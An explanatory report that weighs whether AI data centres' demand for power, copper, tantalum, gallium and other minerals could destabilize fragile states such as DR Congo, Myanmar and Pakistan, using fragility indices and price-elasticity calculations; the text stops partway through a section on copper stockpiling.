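# Could AI's demand for power, water and minerals destabilize fragile states?

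## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Servers that run AI models contain tantalum capacitors, components that keep a chip's supply voltage steady. About 15 percent of the world's tantalum comes from mines around Rubaya, a town in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo). M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, taxes the coltan mined there, which is the ore that contains tantalum. Some of that ore may have reached Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026).

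AI systems run in data centres, buildings full of servers that use electricity day and night, much of it from gas-fired power stations, and often need water for cooling. Data centres also need copper for cables and transformers, and tantalum, gallium and dozens of other materials for electronics. Most data centres are in rich countries and China, but some of the materials come from countries at war, or from countries whose governments depend on a single export. Poor countries with hardly any data centres also buy gas, diesel and fertiliser on the same world markets as everyone else. Could AI's extra demand push such countries towards unrest, war or collapse?

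For that to happen, four things have to occur in turn:

1. AI adds a noticeable amount to the demand for some material or fuel.
2. The added demand raises a price or creates a shortage.
3. The price or shortage changes the income of households, a government or an armed group, or what that income will buy.
4. That change produces unrest, violence or the collapse of a state.

Each step depends on the one before it, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would happen one time in sixteen. The effect can also shrink from one step to the next. How much a price rises depends on how readily mines and gas fields can increase output, which economists call the price elasticity of supply, and a government with money to spare can absorb the increase before it reaches households.

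The chain runs through prices, so the metal's physical path matters less than it seems to. Smelters usually mix ore from several countries, so nobody can say which capacitor holds tantalum from Rubaya. But a server maker that bought only Australian tantalum would still add to world demand, and the higher price would still reach Rubaya through traders. Finding Rubaya tantalum in an AI server would also show little about AI's effect if M23 could have sold the same ore to a phone manufacturer for the same money. The relevant measure is AI's share, the part of a price rise or other effect that would not have occurred without AI's demand. If copper rises by 10 percent in a year and would have risen by 8 percent without AI data centres, AI's share is two percentage points. The rest comes from power grids, electric cars, mine accidents and other causes.

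### Who is worried, and who is not

Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates the links between natural resources and conflict, spent a year tracing coltan from Rubaya into Rwanda, then to smelters in China and Kazakhstan, and on to capacitor makers. The group is concerned with electronics in general, and lists smartphones, laptops and cars. Samsung told the group that it had reviewed its dealings with one of the Chinese smelters and had no concerns, while Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft did not reply to requests for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major electronic firms allegedly sourcing conflict coltan* (2026).

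Other researchers put AI at the centre. Lehnen and Cotula (2026) wrote *Energy-defence-AI convergence spurs demand for critical minerals* for the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation in London. They argue that forecasts of mineral demand have looked mainly at the energy transition and left out two growing buyers, the arms industry and AI. They expect the combined demand to put more pressure on mining regions and the people who live there. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of AI and mining specialists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who raised similar concerns. One participant with long experience of Congolese mining said that many early transparency schemes there had largely failed because nobody enforced them, and the group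 saw the same weakness across AI's supply chain.

These warnings draw on a long and well-documented record of mining in badly governed countries, but the size of AI's contribution is poorly documented. Lehnen and Cotula say that reliable projections of AI's mineral demand are scarce, and the Princeton group also worked from limited data. In Bos and Munoz Padros (2025), *Critical minerals contribute to instability in Africa*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, the Congolese lawyer Jimmy Munguriek links the conflicts between Rwanda and DR Congo to coltan, but adds that a regional agreement on how to exploit the minerals could be a source of stability.

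On energy, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments, takes a calmer view. In 2025 it projected that data centres of all kinds would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, slightly under 3 percent of the world total. Lehnen and Cotula cite the same figure and compare it with Japan's electricity consumption. Both comparisons are fair. Data centres that use a small share of the world's electricity can still take a large share of one regional gas market. The IEA's figure also leaves the question about minerals open, because a share of world electricity is no guide to the market for an obscure metal.

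### Fragile states

A fragile state is a country whose government has little capacity, legitimacy or control of territory. These weaknesses do not always occur together. IDOS (2025), a German development research institute, scores states separately on authority, capacity and legitimacy. It finds Colombia and South Africa weak mainly in authority, Ghana and Sierra Leone mainly in capacity, and Yemen and Somalia in all three. Each weakness affects the chain above differently. Where authority is weak, an armed group can tax a mine; where capacity is weak, the government cannot subsidise fuel through a price spike; and where legitimacy is weak, higher bus fares may set off protests by people who were already angry. The OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage it, which fits price shocks particularly well.

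Two organisations publish the best-known lists, and they define fragility differently. The World Bank uses its lists to decide how it operates in difficult places. Since July 2026 it has published two, which its *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) explains. One names 24 countries with widespread political violence. A country qualifies if at least 20 percent of its people live in districts or provinces with elevated numbers of conflict deaths over the preceding year. The other names countries that are poor enough to borrow from the Bank's fund for the poorest countries and whose policies and institutions score below 3.0 on the Bank's own assessment. A country can be on both lists. Before that, the Bank published a single list with two columns. In the last edition, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, the conflict column included DR Congo and Myanmar. The column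 for institutional and social fragility included Tuvalu and Kiribati, small Pacific states that are neither at war nor close to it.

The Fragile States Index covers far more countries. In its *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (2024), The Fund for Peace, a research group in Washington, scored 179 countries on twelve indicators, including the security forces, economic decline, public services and refugees. The maximum score is 120, and a higher score means a more fragile state. The group's staff combine statistics from bodies such as the United Nations with a computer search of roughly 45 to 50 million English-language articles and reports a year, and researchers then review each country by hand. The 2024 edition covers events up to the end of 2023, so it does not reflect M23's capture of the Rubaya mines.

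A high score on such an index does not mean war. Zambia and Russia have similar scores, 81.2 and 81.6, but very different places on the 2026 Global Peace Index, which ranks countries by how peaceful they are. Russia is last, according to Vision of Humanity's *Record conflicts drive peace to historic low as AI warfare surges* (2026), and Zambia is 82nd, according to Vision of Humanity's *2026 Global Peace Index* (2026).

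Fragility also tends to be long-standing. According to the World Bank's *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, nearly three-quarters of the economies on the Bank's former list had been there for over a decade. That is longer than the boom in AI data centres has lasted, so AI cannot have made these states fragile. It could still hurt them, because the Bank says swings in commodity prices are among the shocks to which they are most exposed, and their governments have little money to respond.

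### Onset and intensity

Onset is the start of a new conflict, and intensity is how violent a conflict is once it exists. *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations* (Khadan and Selcuk, 2025) uses data from Uppsala University in Sweden, which count an event each time an organised group uses armed force and at least one person dies as a direct result. The paper classes a conflict as medium intensity at 50 or more deaths per million inhabitants, which is 5,000 deaths in a country of 100 million.

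Eastern Congo shows why a war's onset and its later intensity need separate explanations. War there has gone on for nearly three decades. Global Witness notes that M23 took little interest in minerals at first. The group captured the Rubaya mines only in April 2024, about two years into the present round of fighting. Coltan money can hardly explain why that war began, but it may well explain some of its later intensity, since coltan has become a major source of funds for M23.

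### Rent, loot and wages

Resource rent is the income from a resource above the cost of producing it, including ordinary wages and an ordinary return on the owner's investment. Suppose a kilogram of ore sells for $60 and costs $45 to dig and carry to market, leaving a rent of $15. If the price rises by 10 percent, to $66, and costs stay the same, the rent rises by 40 percent, to $21. A modest price change therefore affects whoever collects the rent, which might be a mining company, a finance ministry or a militia, much more than it affects the buyer.

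Minerals differ in how easily armed groups can profit from them. A lootable mineral is one that people with simple tools can dig and armed groups can tax or smuggle. Coltan is lootable because miners dig it by hand and carry it out by motorbike, so an armed group can tax it with little more than a roadblock and a book of receipts. Copper from a large industrial mine is harder to loot because it requires heavy machinery, a steady power supply and a processing plant, and rebels who seized the site would struggle to run it. Gallium comes mostly from aluminium refining, so there is no gallium mine to seize.

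A higher price can then raise or lower violence. Under the predation effect, violence rises because the resource becomes more worth seizing, so armed groups fight harder to take it or hold it. Under the opportunity-cost effect, violence falls because the higher price raises wages, and people who can earn a decent living by mining have less reason to join an armed group. Both effects can operate at the same mine at the same time. The balance depends on how many people the mine employs, how much of the extra money the diggers keep, and whether anyone can take it from them. If M23 collects a flat tax on each kilogram, a price rise at first benefits diggers and traders, and the group gains only when output grows or it raises the tax.

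A fall in price reverses both effects. The mine becomes less worth fighting over, but the diggers lose income, and an armed group may be the only employer left nearby. A slump in AI investment could therefore lead to violence, as a boom could, at least in countries that sell the materials.

### Three kinds of exposed country

Armed groups tax coltan mines in DR Congo and rare-earth mines in Myanmar, where rebels control mines near the Chinese border. In both countries, AI's demand would do harm mainly through predation, by making an existing war longer or bloodier. The main reason to doubt this is the opportunity-cost effect.

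Zambia is exposed through its government's budget, which depends heavily on copper. Large companies mine the copper, and no rebel army is in a position to take the proceeds. A price rise mostly helps the treasury, but the danger is that the government borrows and hires during the boom and then has to cut when the price falls. DR Congo faces the same risk, because the copper and cobalt mines in its south, far from the fighting around Rubaya, supply much of the state's revenue.

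Bangladesh and Pakistan, by contrast, import fuel and some of their food, so higher prices hurt them from the start through power cuts, more expensive fertiliser and bread, and less foreign currency for everything else. Predation and the opportunity-cost effect of a mining wage matter little here. Violence would instead develop from protest against the government, and Pakistan is less able to absorb the losses. It was among the ten countries that held two-thirds of the people facing food crises in 2025, according to Arab News' *Pakistan among 10 countries home to two-thirds of world's most hungry* (2026).

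The table sets out where the five countries stood in the 2024 Fragile States Index and on the World Bank's last single list.

| Country | Main exposure | Score (maximum 120) | Rank (of 179) | On the Bank's list to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | Armed groups tax mines; budget depends on copper and cobalt | 106.7 | 5 | Yes, under conflict |
| Myanmar | Armed groups tax mines | 100.0 | 11 | Yes, under conflict |
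| Pakistan | Imports fuel and food | 91.7 | 27 | No |
| Bangladesh | Imports fuel and food | 85.9 | 37 | No |
| Zambia | Budget depends on copper | 81.2 | 50 | No |

DR Congo belongs to all of these groups, so a general rise in commodity prices could bring the finance ministry in Kinshasa more revenue from copper and M23 more from coltan, while a family in Goma, the largest city under M23's control, would pay more for flour. DR Congo, Sudan and Nigeria together accounted for a third of the people in food crises worldwide in 2025.

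## How much electricity and metal AI uses

AI's demand for resources could destabilize fragile states only if it adds noticeably to total demand. Few people have directly measured how much it adds. Analysts mostly count the total used by data centres, which also process payments, stream films, store photographs and mine cryptocurrency, so most published figures overstate what AI uses there.

### Electricity

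In its 2026 update, the IEA estimated that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. It expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, some 3 percent of world demand. That forecast is almost the same as the one it made a year earlier. Electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI is growing much faster. It rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

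Those growth rates limit how much electricity AI sites can be using. All data centres used about 70 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024. If AI sites had caused the whole increase, a 50 percent rise would have taken them from 140 to 210 terawatt-hours, or about 0.8 percent of the world's electricity. Ordinary data centres almost certainly grew too, so the real figure is lower. Tripling 210 would give 630 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 2 percent of world demand. Some AI also runs on ordinary cloud servers, and nobody publishes how much, so the total for AI could be somewhat higher.

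AI's part in the growth of demand is also modest. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) forecasts that data centres will account for less than 10 percent of the growth in world electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Factories, electric cars and air conditioners will add more. Servers with the specialised chips that AI needs will cause almost half of the data-centre increase, or under 5 percent of world growth, not counting the power used to cool them.

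Forecasts beyond 2030 vary widely. The IEA's 2025 scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 terawatt-hours, if AI disappoints or construction stalls, to more than 1,700. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, those queries would use under 4 terawatt-hours a year. But people are moving to uses such as video generation and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

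Very little of this electricity comes from grids in fragile states. The United States and China account for nearly 80 percent of the expected growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030. Data centres in the United States used about 540 kilowatt-hours per inhabitant in 2024, while those in Africa used less than one. Any harm to fragile states from this demand must therefore come through world markets, mainly the gas market.

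### Copper

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate for copper, starting from the amount in a data centre per megawatt of capacity. A centre for training AI models contains about 39 tonnes per megawatt, or 47 in China, while an ordinary corporate data centre contains 32 and a cryptocurrency site 21. The servers hold only 2 to 7 tonnes of that, and most of the rest is in cables, switchgear, cooling and backup equipment. Spare equipment explains much of the difference between types of site. Cryptocurrency miners can tolerate a power cut, so they need less of it, while Chinese operators often install two of everything in the power system.

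The analysts then multiply the copper needed per megawatt by the capacity that opens each year, about 20 gigawatts (20,000 megawatts) in 2025 and 28 in 2030. At an average of 35 tonnes per megawatt, the data centres opening in 2025 would need about 700,000 tonnes of copper. They also add the copper in the wind and solar farms that supply data centres, and a share of the copper in power lines proportional to the electricity data centres use. The total is 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, about 4 percent of world demand of 28 million, and 1.8 million in 2030, about 5 percent of 33.5 million.

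AI accounts for only part of data centres' copper demand. S&P Global lists training centres separately, at about 0.3 million tonnes in 2025 (roughly 1 percent of world copper demand) and slightly over 1 million in 2030 (roughly 3 percent). It groups the sites where people use finished models with ordinary cloud computing, so AI's full share lies between the training figure and the data-centre total.

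The 2040 forecast of 2.5 million tonnes of copper needs more caution, because 1.1 million of that is for a "robotics new wave", which the analysts assume will begin in 2037 and follow the same path as the building boom after ChatGPT's release. Without that wave, data centres would need less copper in 2040 than in 2030.

Fifteen companies supported the study, most of them mining companies, including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan. The others include the commodity trader Trafigura and Google. A forecast of shortage helps mining companies that want faster permits, and Google would benefit from faster construction of power lines. S&P Global describes the analysis as independent and publishes enough of its method to show which choices raise the total. Its main forecast assumes that new data centres will always find enough power, and it counts all the backup equipment. S&P Global also expects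 world copper demand to grow by 14 million tonnes by 2040, twice the roughly 7 million that the IEA expects, so its higher figure for data centres is consistent with its higher forecast for copper overall.

Other estimates are lower. The IEA puts the copper needed for data-centre capacity added in 2030 at 512,000 tonnes, or 2 percent of world demand in 2024, according to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. The figure covers all data centres, not only those used for AI, and the article doesn't mention the wider grid. The bank Morgan Stanley forecast 740,000 tonnes for 2026, or 2.1 percent of demand, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). That percentage implies a world market of about 35 million tonnes, compared with S&P Global's 29 million for 2026, probably because the bank counts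 more scrap. Using S&P Global's total, the share would be 2.5 percent.

Estimates of how much copper data centers use differ mostly because some include the power grid and others don't. *Copper* (2026), by the commodity-data company Kpler, shows this most clearly because it counts the buildings and the grid separately. It starts from a Microsoft campus in Chicago with 2,177 tonnes of copper for 81 megawatts, or about 27 tonnes per megawatt. Kpler expects 15 to 20 gigawatts to open in 2026. At 27 to 40 tonnes per megawatt, its central estimate for the buildings is half a million tonnes, under 2 percent of refined copper use. Grid reinforcement adds 300,000 to 500,000 tonnes, for a total of 0.8 to 1 million, not far from S&P Global's 1.2 million for the same year.

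Kpler also estimates that AI accounts for 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of the copper in 2026, or 0.3 to 0.7 percent of world use. This counts the extra metal in AI designs and the capacity that nobody would have built without AI. The estimate is the closest published figure to AI's share as defined earlier.

On S&P Global's figures, data centres account for about one-seventh of the growth in world copper demand between 2025 and 2030, or 0.7 million of 5.1 million tonnes. Kpler argues that AI dominates the growth in copper demand, but it compares data centres' total use, half a million tonnes, with this year's increase in world use. Data centres were already using several hundred thousand tonnes in 2025, and only the increase since then counts as growth. In the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), the energy sector, which includes grids, electric cars, batteries and solar panels,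 accounts on average for about three-quarters of the 2025 growth in demand for copper, battery materials and rare earths. Some of those grids serve data centres, but most do not.

### Gallium, tantalum and other small markets

The copper market is large enough to absorb a big new buyer, but the market for gallium, which is used in some of the chips that convert and control electric power, is tiny. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres could need up to a tenth of today's gallium supply by 2030. The world produced only about 909 tonnes in 2025, 99 percent of it in China, according to US Geological Survey data compiled in *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026).

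Gallium is mostly a by-product of aluminium production, so few producers would refine more aluminium just because gallium prices rose. Germanium, which is used in high-performance optical fibre, is likewise a by-product of zinc and coal. The IEA ranks both among the materials most exposed to supply disruption, but it gives no figure for AI's use of germanium.

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, which data centres need for hard disks and for the motors in fans and pumps. The IEA estimates that data centres' demand for rare earths in 2030 will equal 3 percent of 2024 demand. China mined 69 percent of the world's rare earths in 2025, and Myanmar is a much smaller producer.

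Tantalum matters most for fragile states. World output is around 2,500 tonnes a year, and DR Congo accounts for 51 percent of mine output, according to US Geological Survey figures cited by TrendForce, a market research company. No agency publishes how much of this AI uses. The most widely circulated figure comes from a brokerage report quoted in Yicai Global's *AI Demand, African Supply Disruptions Send Tantalum Prices Higher* (2026). According to the report, each of Nvidia's GB200 servers needs 3,000 to 5,000 tantalum capacitors, compared with 30 to 50 in an ordinary machine.

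An AI server would contain little tantalum even with a hundred times as many capacitors as an ordinary one. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists 0.3 grams of tantalum in a standard server. If the capacitors in an AI server are about the same size, it holds around 30 grams, and manufacturers would have to build more than 800,000 such servers a year to use 1 percent of the world's tantalum. The capacitors may be larger, since AI servers need higher capacitance. The brokerage may also have compared a whole cabinet of AI chips with a single ordinary machine, in which case the real difference is smaller.

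Sales figures give a second rough estimate. Metalnomist's *Yageo AI Demand Lifts Sales as Tantalum Capacitors Gain Strategic Importance* (2026) reports that AI accounts for about 13 percent of sales at Yageo, a Taiwanese component maker. Yageo makes around 40 percent of polymer tantalum capacitors, the type AI servers use, according to Argus. Capacitors take about a third of all tantalum, so if AI bought 13 percent of them, it would account for about 4 percent of tantalum use. But Yageo sells many other components, and AI customers may buy more than 13 percent of its tantalum capacitors. In October 2025, notebook computers were still the biggest market for polymer tantalum capacitors, Yageo's former technology chief told Argus in *Q&A* (2025).

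Neither estimate includes the tantalum used in thin films inside chips. The best guess for AI's total share of tantalum demand is a few percent, but 10 percent is possible. A representative of the industry's trade body told Argus that AI was a big driver of demand but gave no figure. That is compatible with a small share, because a buyer's purchases can account for much of a year's growth if they are rising fast enough.

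There are no published figures for AI's share of tin and tungsten use, but the amounts in each server allow a rough estimate. Schön and colleagues report that a standard server contains 60 grams of tin, mostly in solder, and 10 grams of tungsten. A million such servers would contain 60 tonnes of tin, while the world's mines produce around 300,000 tonnes a year. If an AI server needed a hundred times as much of each metal, a million of them would take about 2 percent of a year's mined tin and a little over 1 percent of a year's mined tungsten.

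Data centres use cobalt, DR Congo's other big export, mainly in batteries, though many of their batteries contain none. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. If those batteries could run for four hours at full power, they would hold about 100 gigawatt-hours, or 7 percent of global battery purchases in 2025.

The table brings these figures together. A country counts as fragile here if it was on the World Bank's last single list.

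| Material | Data centres' share of the world market | Main producers | Any fragile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | About 4% in 2025 with the grid (S&P Global); under 2% in 2026 without it (Kpler) | Chile 23%, DR Congo 14%, Peru 12% | Yes, DR Congo |
| Silicon metal | 2% by 2030 (IEA) | China 87%, Brazil 4%, Norway 3% | No |
| Rare earths | 3% by 2030 (IEA) | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7%; also Myanmar | Yes, Myanmar |
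| Gallium | 10–11% by 2030 (IEA) | China 99% | No |
| Tantalum | No published figure; AI perhaps a few percent | DR Congo 51%; also Rwanda and Nigeria | Yes, including DR Congo |
| Tin | No published figure; probably low | China, Indonesia, Peru, Myanmar, DR Congo | Yes, Myanmar and DR Congo |
| Tungsten | No published figure; probably low | China 79%, Vietnam 4%, Kazakhstan 3% | No |
| Germanium | No published figure | China | No |
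| Cobalt | No published figure; probably low | DR Congo 73%, Indonesia 14%, Russia 2% | Yes, DR Congo |

Data centres will buy several thousand times more copper than gallium by weight, but their share of the gallium market will be several times larger than their share of the copper market. AI's share tends to be small in large markets, though it can be large in small ones. The risk to fragile states would be greater if they dominated the small markets, but China produces almost all gallium, the metal with the highest measured AI share. AI is a minor buyer of copper and cobalt, DR Congo's biggest exports. Tantalum is the exception because its market is small and depends on a country at war, but the figure for AI's share of that market is a guess.

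### What nobody has measured

Schön and colleagues had to use an ordinary server because server makers keep their designs secret. They conclude that AI servers need more copper, aluminium and rare earths than ordinary ones, partly because liquid cooling uses metal plates and heat exchangers, but they cannot say how much more.

S&P Global's copper estimate also leaves out new servers installed in existing data centres, because it multiplies copper per megawatt by newly opened capacity. The world had about 151 gigawatts of data centres in 2025. If operators replace servers every six years, they refit about 25 gigawatts a year, and at 2 to 7 tonnes per megawatt that would take another 50,000 to 175,000 tonnes of copper a year, less whatever they recycle. The omission would matter more for tantalum, which is in the servers themselves. The IEA's electricity figures cover data centres but not the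 factories that make the chips.

AI's effect on the rest of the economy could be larger than any of these. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. By comparison, data centres will use about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, and electricity is only around a fifth of the energy that households and businesses use. The IEA also finds that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could cut household and business energy use by about 3 percent by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. AI could therefore raise or lower the world's total energy use, though data centres will use more power either way.

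## How extra demand becomes a higher price

By S&P Global's figures, data centres will need about 0.7 million tonnes more copper in 2030 than in 2025, which is 2.5 percent of the 28 million tonnes the world used in 2025. This extra demand could raise the copper price by 2.5 percent or by more than 10 percent, depending on how quickly mines can produce more and how easily other buyers can use less.

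### Price elasticity

Price elasticity is the percentage by which supply or demand changes when the price changes by one percent. If the price of copper rises 10 percent and mines produce 1.5 percent more that year, the elasticity of supply is 0.15. If buyers use 1 percent less, the elasticity of demand is 0.1. Economists write this as −0.1, but the minus sign isn't needed here. They call supply or demand inelastic when its elasticity is below 1.

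When a new buyer arrives, the price has to rise until extra output and reduced use elsewhere cover the new purchases. With the elasticities above, each 1 percent rise in price closes 0.25 percentage points of the gap, so a gap of 2.5 percent takes a price rise of about 10 percent.

For larger gaps the sum needs a little algebra. Measure quantities as a fraction of what the market traded before, and let r be the new price divided by the old one. Buyers now want (1 + d) × r^(−e), where d is the added share of demand and e is the elasticity of demand. Producers offer (1 − l) × r^s, where l is the share of supply lost, for example in a mine accident, and s is the elasticity of supply. The price settles where the two amounts are equal, so

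new price / old price = ((1 + d) / (1 − l)) ^ (1 / (s + e))

If the two elasticities sum to 1, a 10 percent gap raises the price by 10 percent. If they sum to 0.25, the exponent is 4 and the same gap raises the price by 46 percent. The rule assumes that the elasticities are the same at every price, that nobody stores metal, and that there is one world market. All three assumptions failed somewhere in 2025 and 2026.

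### Why the exponent is large for metals

The average copper mine takes 17 years to go from discovery to first production, according to S&P Global's *Copper supply gap to widen 24% by 2040 as electrification accelerates* (2026), while a data centre takes about six months to build, according to McKay's *Copper's AI wobble is a blip as squeeze set to continue* (2026). Until new mines open, companies can only run existing ones harder, and the extra output depends on a mine's reserves and on which other minerals it extracts (Banque de France, 2025). Smelters cannot fill the gap because they are short of ore. The IEA reports that the benchmark fee they charge for processing copper ore fell to zero for 2026, the lowest ever.

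The supply of by-product metals such as gallium responds even less to price. Nearly all cobalt, for example, comes from copper and nickel mines. Suppose a mine earns 90 percent of its revenue from copper and 10 percent from cobalt. If the cobalt price doubles, revenue rises by 10 percent, about as much as if the copper price had risen by 11 percent. That gives the owner little reason to dig faster, and a 20 percent rise in the cobalt price gives almost none. *Modeling interconnected minerals markets with multicommodity supply curves* (Ryter, Bhuwalka and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about by-products in general, that their output follows the economics of the host metal. Tantalum is a mixed case. Congolese miners dig coltan, a tantalum ore, as their main product, while Australian companies get tantalum from lithium mines and will produce more of it mainly when lithium is profitable.

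Price increases hardly affect most buyers, because the metal is a small part of the cost of what they sell. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. If an AI server contains 30 grams of tantalum, as roughly estimated earlier, the metal in it cost about $12 at the end of 2025 and about $31 six months later. That $19 increase is too small to affect orders for a machine that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Copper is a partial exception because it makes up 10 to 15 percent of the price of transformers and power cables, so their manufacturers have a reason to use less of it.

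Published estimates of these elasticities are low, but they vary. *Understanding market sensitivity* (Shojaeddini, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Geological Survey, found that both supply and demand were inelastic within a year for all 74 minerals it covered. *The Power of Prices* (Bogmans, Pescatori and colleagues, 2024) compared commodities using data from 1960 to 2021 and found that supply and demand tend to be least elastic for minerals and most elastic for crops.

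*Inference with Granular Instruments in Large Panels* (2026) puts copper's supply elasticity at 0.14, close to a Geological Survey estimate of 0.10. In *Energy Transition Metals*, Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2021) found a much stronger response for copper, about 0.4 within the year. Their estimates for nickel and cobalt were 0.7 and 0.3, and all three were higher over the long term. In *Estimating price elasticity of demand*, Shojaeddini, Alonso and Nassar (2024) estimated demand elasticities for battery materials of 0.45 for cobalt, 0.11 for lithium and 0.09 for nickel, and found that demand for all three had become less elastic over time. If copper buyers respond about as weakly as nickel buyers, copper's supply and demand elasticities sum to between 0.2 and 0.5 in the short run. A sum of 0.25 is reasonable but towards the low, pessimistic end.

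### Two worked examples

The copper example assumes that d is 2.5 percent, that no supply is lost and that the elasticities sum to 0.25. The price is then multiplied by 1.025 to the fourth power, a rise of about 10 percent. This assumes the whole increase in demand arrives at once. If miners have time to respond and the elasticities sum to 1, the price rises by 2.5 percent. Data centres will add the 0.7 million tonnes over five years, and mining companies have had plenty of warning, so a rise of about 5 percent looks more realistic than 10.

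The tantalum example assumes that AI adds 10 percent to demand (d), that 15 percent of supply is lost (l), and that the elasticities again sum to 0.25. The figure for d is the top of the plausible range for AI's total use, so it is a high estimate of what AI could add in a short time. The figure for l is roughly the share of world supply that stopped when the mines at Rubaya collapsed in early 2026. The elasticities are a guess based on other metals. With these values the price rises by about 180 percent, compared with 46 percent from the added demand alone.

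| Sum of elasticities | Copper: demand +2.5% | Tantalum: demand +10% | Tantalum: demand +10%, supply −15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +13% | +61% | +263% |
| 0.25 | +10% | +46% | +180% |
| 0.5 | +5% | +21% | +67% |
| 1 | +2.5% | +10% | +29% |

The effects of extra demand and lost supply on price multiply, which complicates measuring AI's share of the rise. At a sum of 0.25, the lost supply alone would raise the price of tantalum by 92 percent. Adding AI's demand takes the rise to 180 percent, so AI's share, by the definition used here, is 88 percentage points, although the same demand in a calm market would have added only 46. By the same definition, the mine accident's share is 134 points. The two shares add up to more than the whole rise because each event raises the price more when the other also happens. If AI added 4 percent to demand instead of 10, the total rise would be 124 percent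 and AI's share would be 32 points.

### What moved prices in 2025 and 2026

Several metals that AI uses became much more expensive during its building boom. Analysts attribute the largest increases mostly to supply-side causes.

| Metal | Price change | Main causes named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | Sixfold, by early 2026 | Export controls, growing demand | IEA |
| Tantalum | +158%, first half of 2026 | Rubaya mine collapses, AI servers | Yicai Global |
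| Cobalt | About +130%, by early 2026 | DR Congo's limits on exports | IEA |
| Copper | About +33%, January 2025 to April 2026 | Mine outages, US stockpiling before tariffs | IEA and trade press |

Tungsten is the easiest to judge. If its elasticities sum to 0.25, losing about 36 percent of supply would raise the price sixfold. A loss that large is quite possible, since China produces 79 percent of the metal and restricts exports. A million AI servers might take a little over 1 percent of a year's output. Without them, the price would have risen about 5.8-fold instead of sixfold.

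Cobalt's published supply and demand elasticities sum to about 0.75, so a 130 percent price rise would require losing a little under half of world supply. DR Congo mines 73 percent of the world's cobalt, and its export limits are enough to explain a loss of that size, with little contribution from AI demand.

Export controls also split the world market. The IEA found gallium selling in Europe for around five times its price in China, and germanium for almost three times. Buyers outside China have access to much less metal than the world total, so the same purchases raise their prices further. AI could therefore have a large effect on gallium prices outside China, though fragile states export hardly any gallium.

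AI's effect on price is hard to estimate for tantalum. Ingots in China rose from about 2,600 yuan a kilogram at the end of 2025 to 7,300 at the end of March 2026, then slipped to about 6,900 by the end of June. If Rubaya's closure removed 15 percent of supply and the elasticities of supply and demand sum to 0.25, demand would also have had to grow by about 8 percent to produce the 158 percent rise. With a sum of 0.2, growth of under 3 percent would be enough, and with a sum of 0.17 the closure would explain the entire rise. AI could therefore account for anywhere from none to about 66 of the 158 percentage points, depending on a sum of elasticities that is little better than a guess.

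Ingot prices peaked at the end of March, after the second of the two collapses, and demand from server makers is unlikely to have jumped and then eased so abruptly. But the ore was already selling for roughly 40 percent or more above its usual range before the first collapse, while Rubaya was still producing. It had sold for $70 to $85 a pound for most of the past 15 years. Argus (2026) assessed it at $128 to $132 on 5 February, up 10 percent in the week after the first accident, which implies about $118 beforehand. AI demand may have contributed to that earlier rise, and so may M23's advance in 2025, which cut off many of the legal export routes. The mine closure probably caused most of the rise in the first half of 2026, and AI contributed some.

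Other producers are increasing output, though not necessarily because of the tantalum price. Liontown Resources, an Australian lithium company, raised its tantalum ore output from 246 tonnes in the second half of 2024 to 591 tonnes in the second half of 2025. That is still far less than Rubaya produces.

*Copper's next shortage is structural, not hype* lists accidents and stoppages in 2025 at Grasberg in Indonesia, at El Teniente and Quebrada Blanca in Chile, and at two mines in Peru. Traders had expected mines to add 3 million tonnes over 2025 and 2026, but they added only about 700,000, according to a Goldman Sachs count that McKay reports. The shortfall of 2.3 million tonnes is about 8 percent of world demand. Kpler estimates AI's copper demand at 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes in 2026, or 0.3 to 0.7 percent of world use. The price of copper rose by about a third, but even if all of AI's demand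 had been new since the start of 2025, it would have raised the price by only 1 to 3 percent, assuming supply and demand elasticities that sum to 0.25.

### Stockpiles and speculation

A growing copper stockpile works like extra demand because it takes up metal that cable makers could otherwise use. In 2026 most of the stockpiling was a response to American trade policy. The US government had considered a tariff on refined copper of 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028. A trader who expects a 15 percent tariff next year can profit by shipping copper to the US now and selling it once the tariff is in force.

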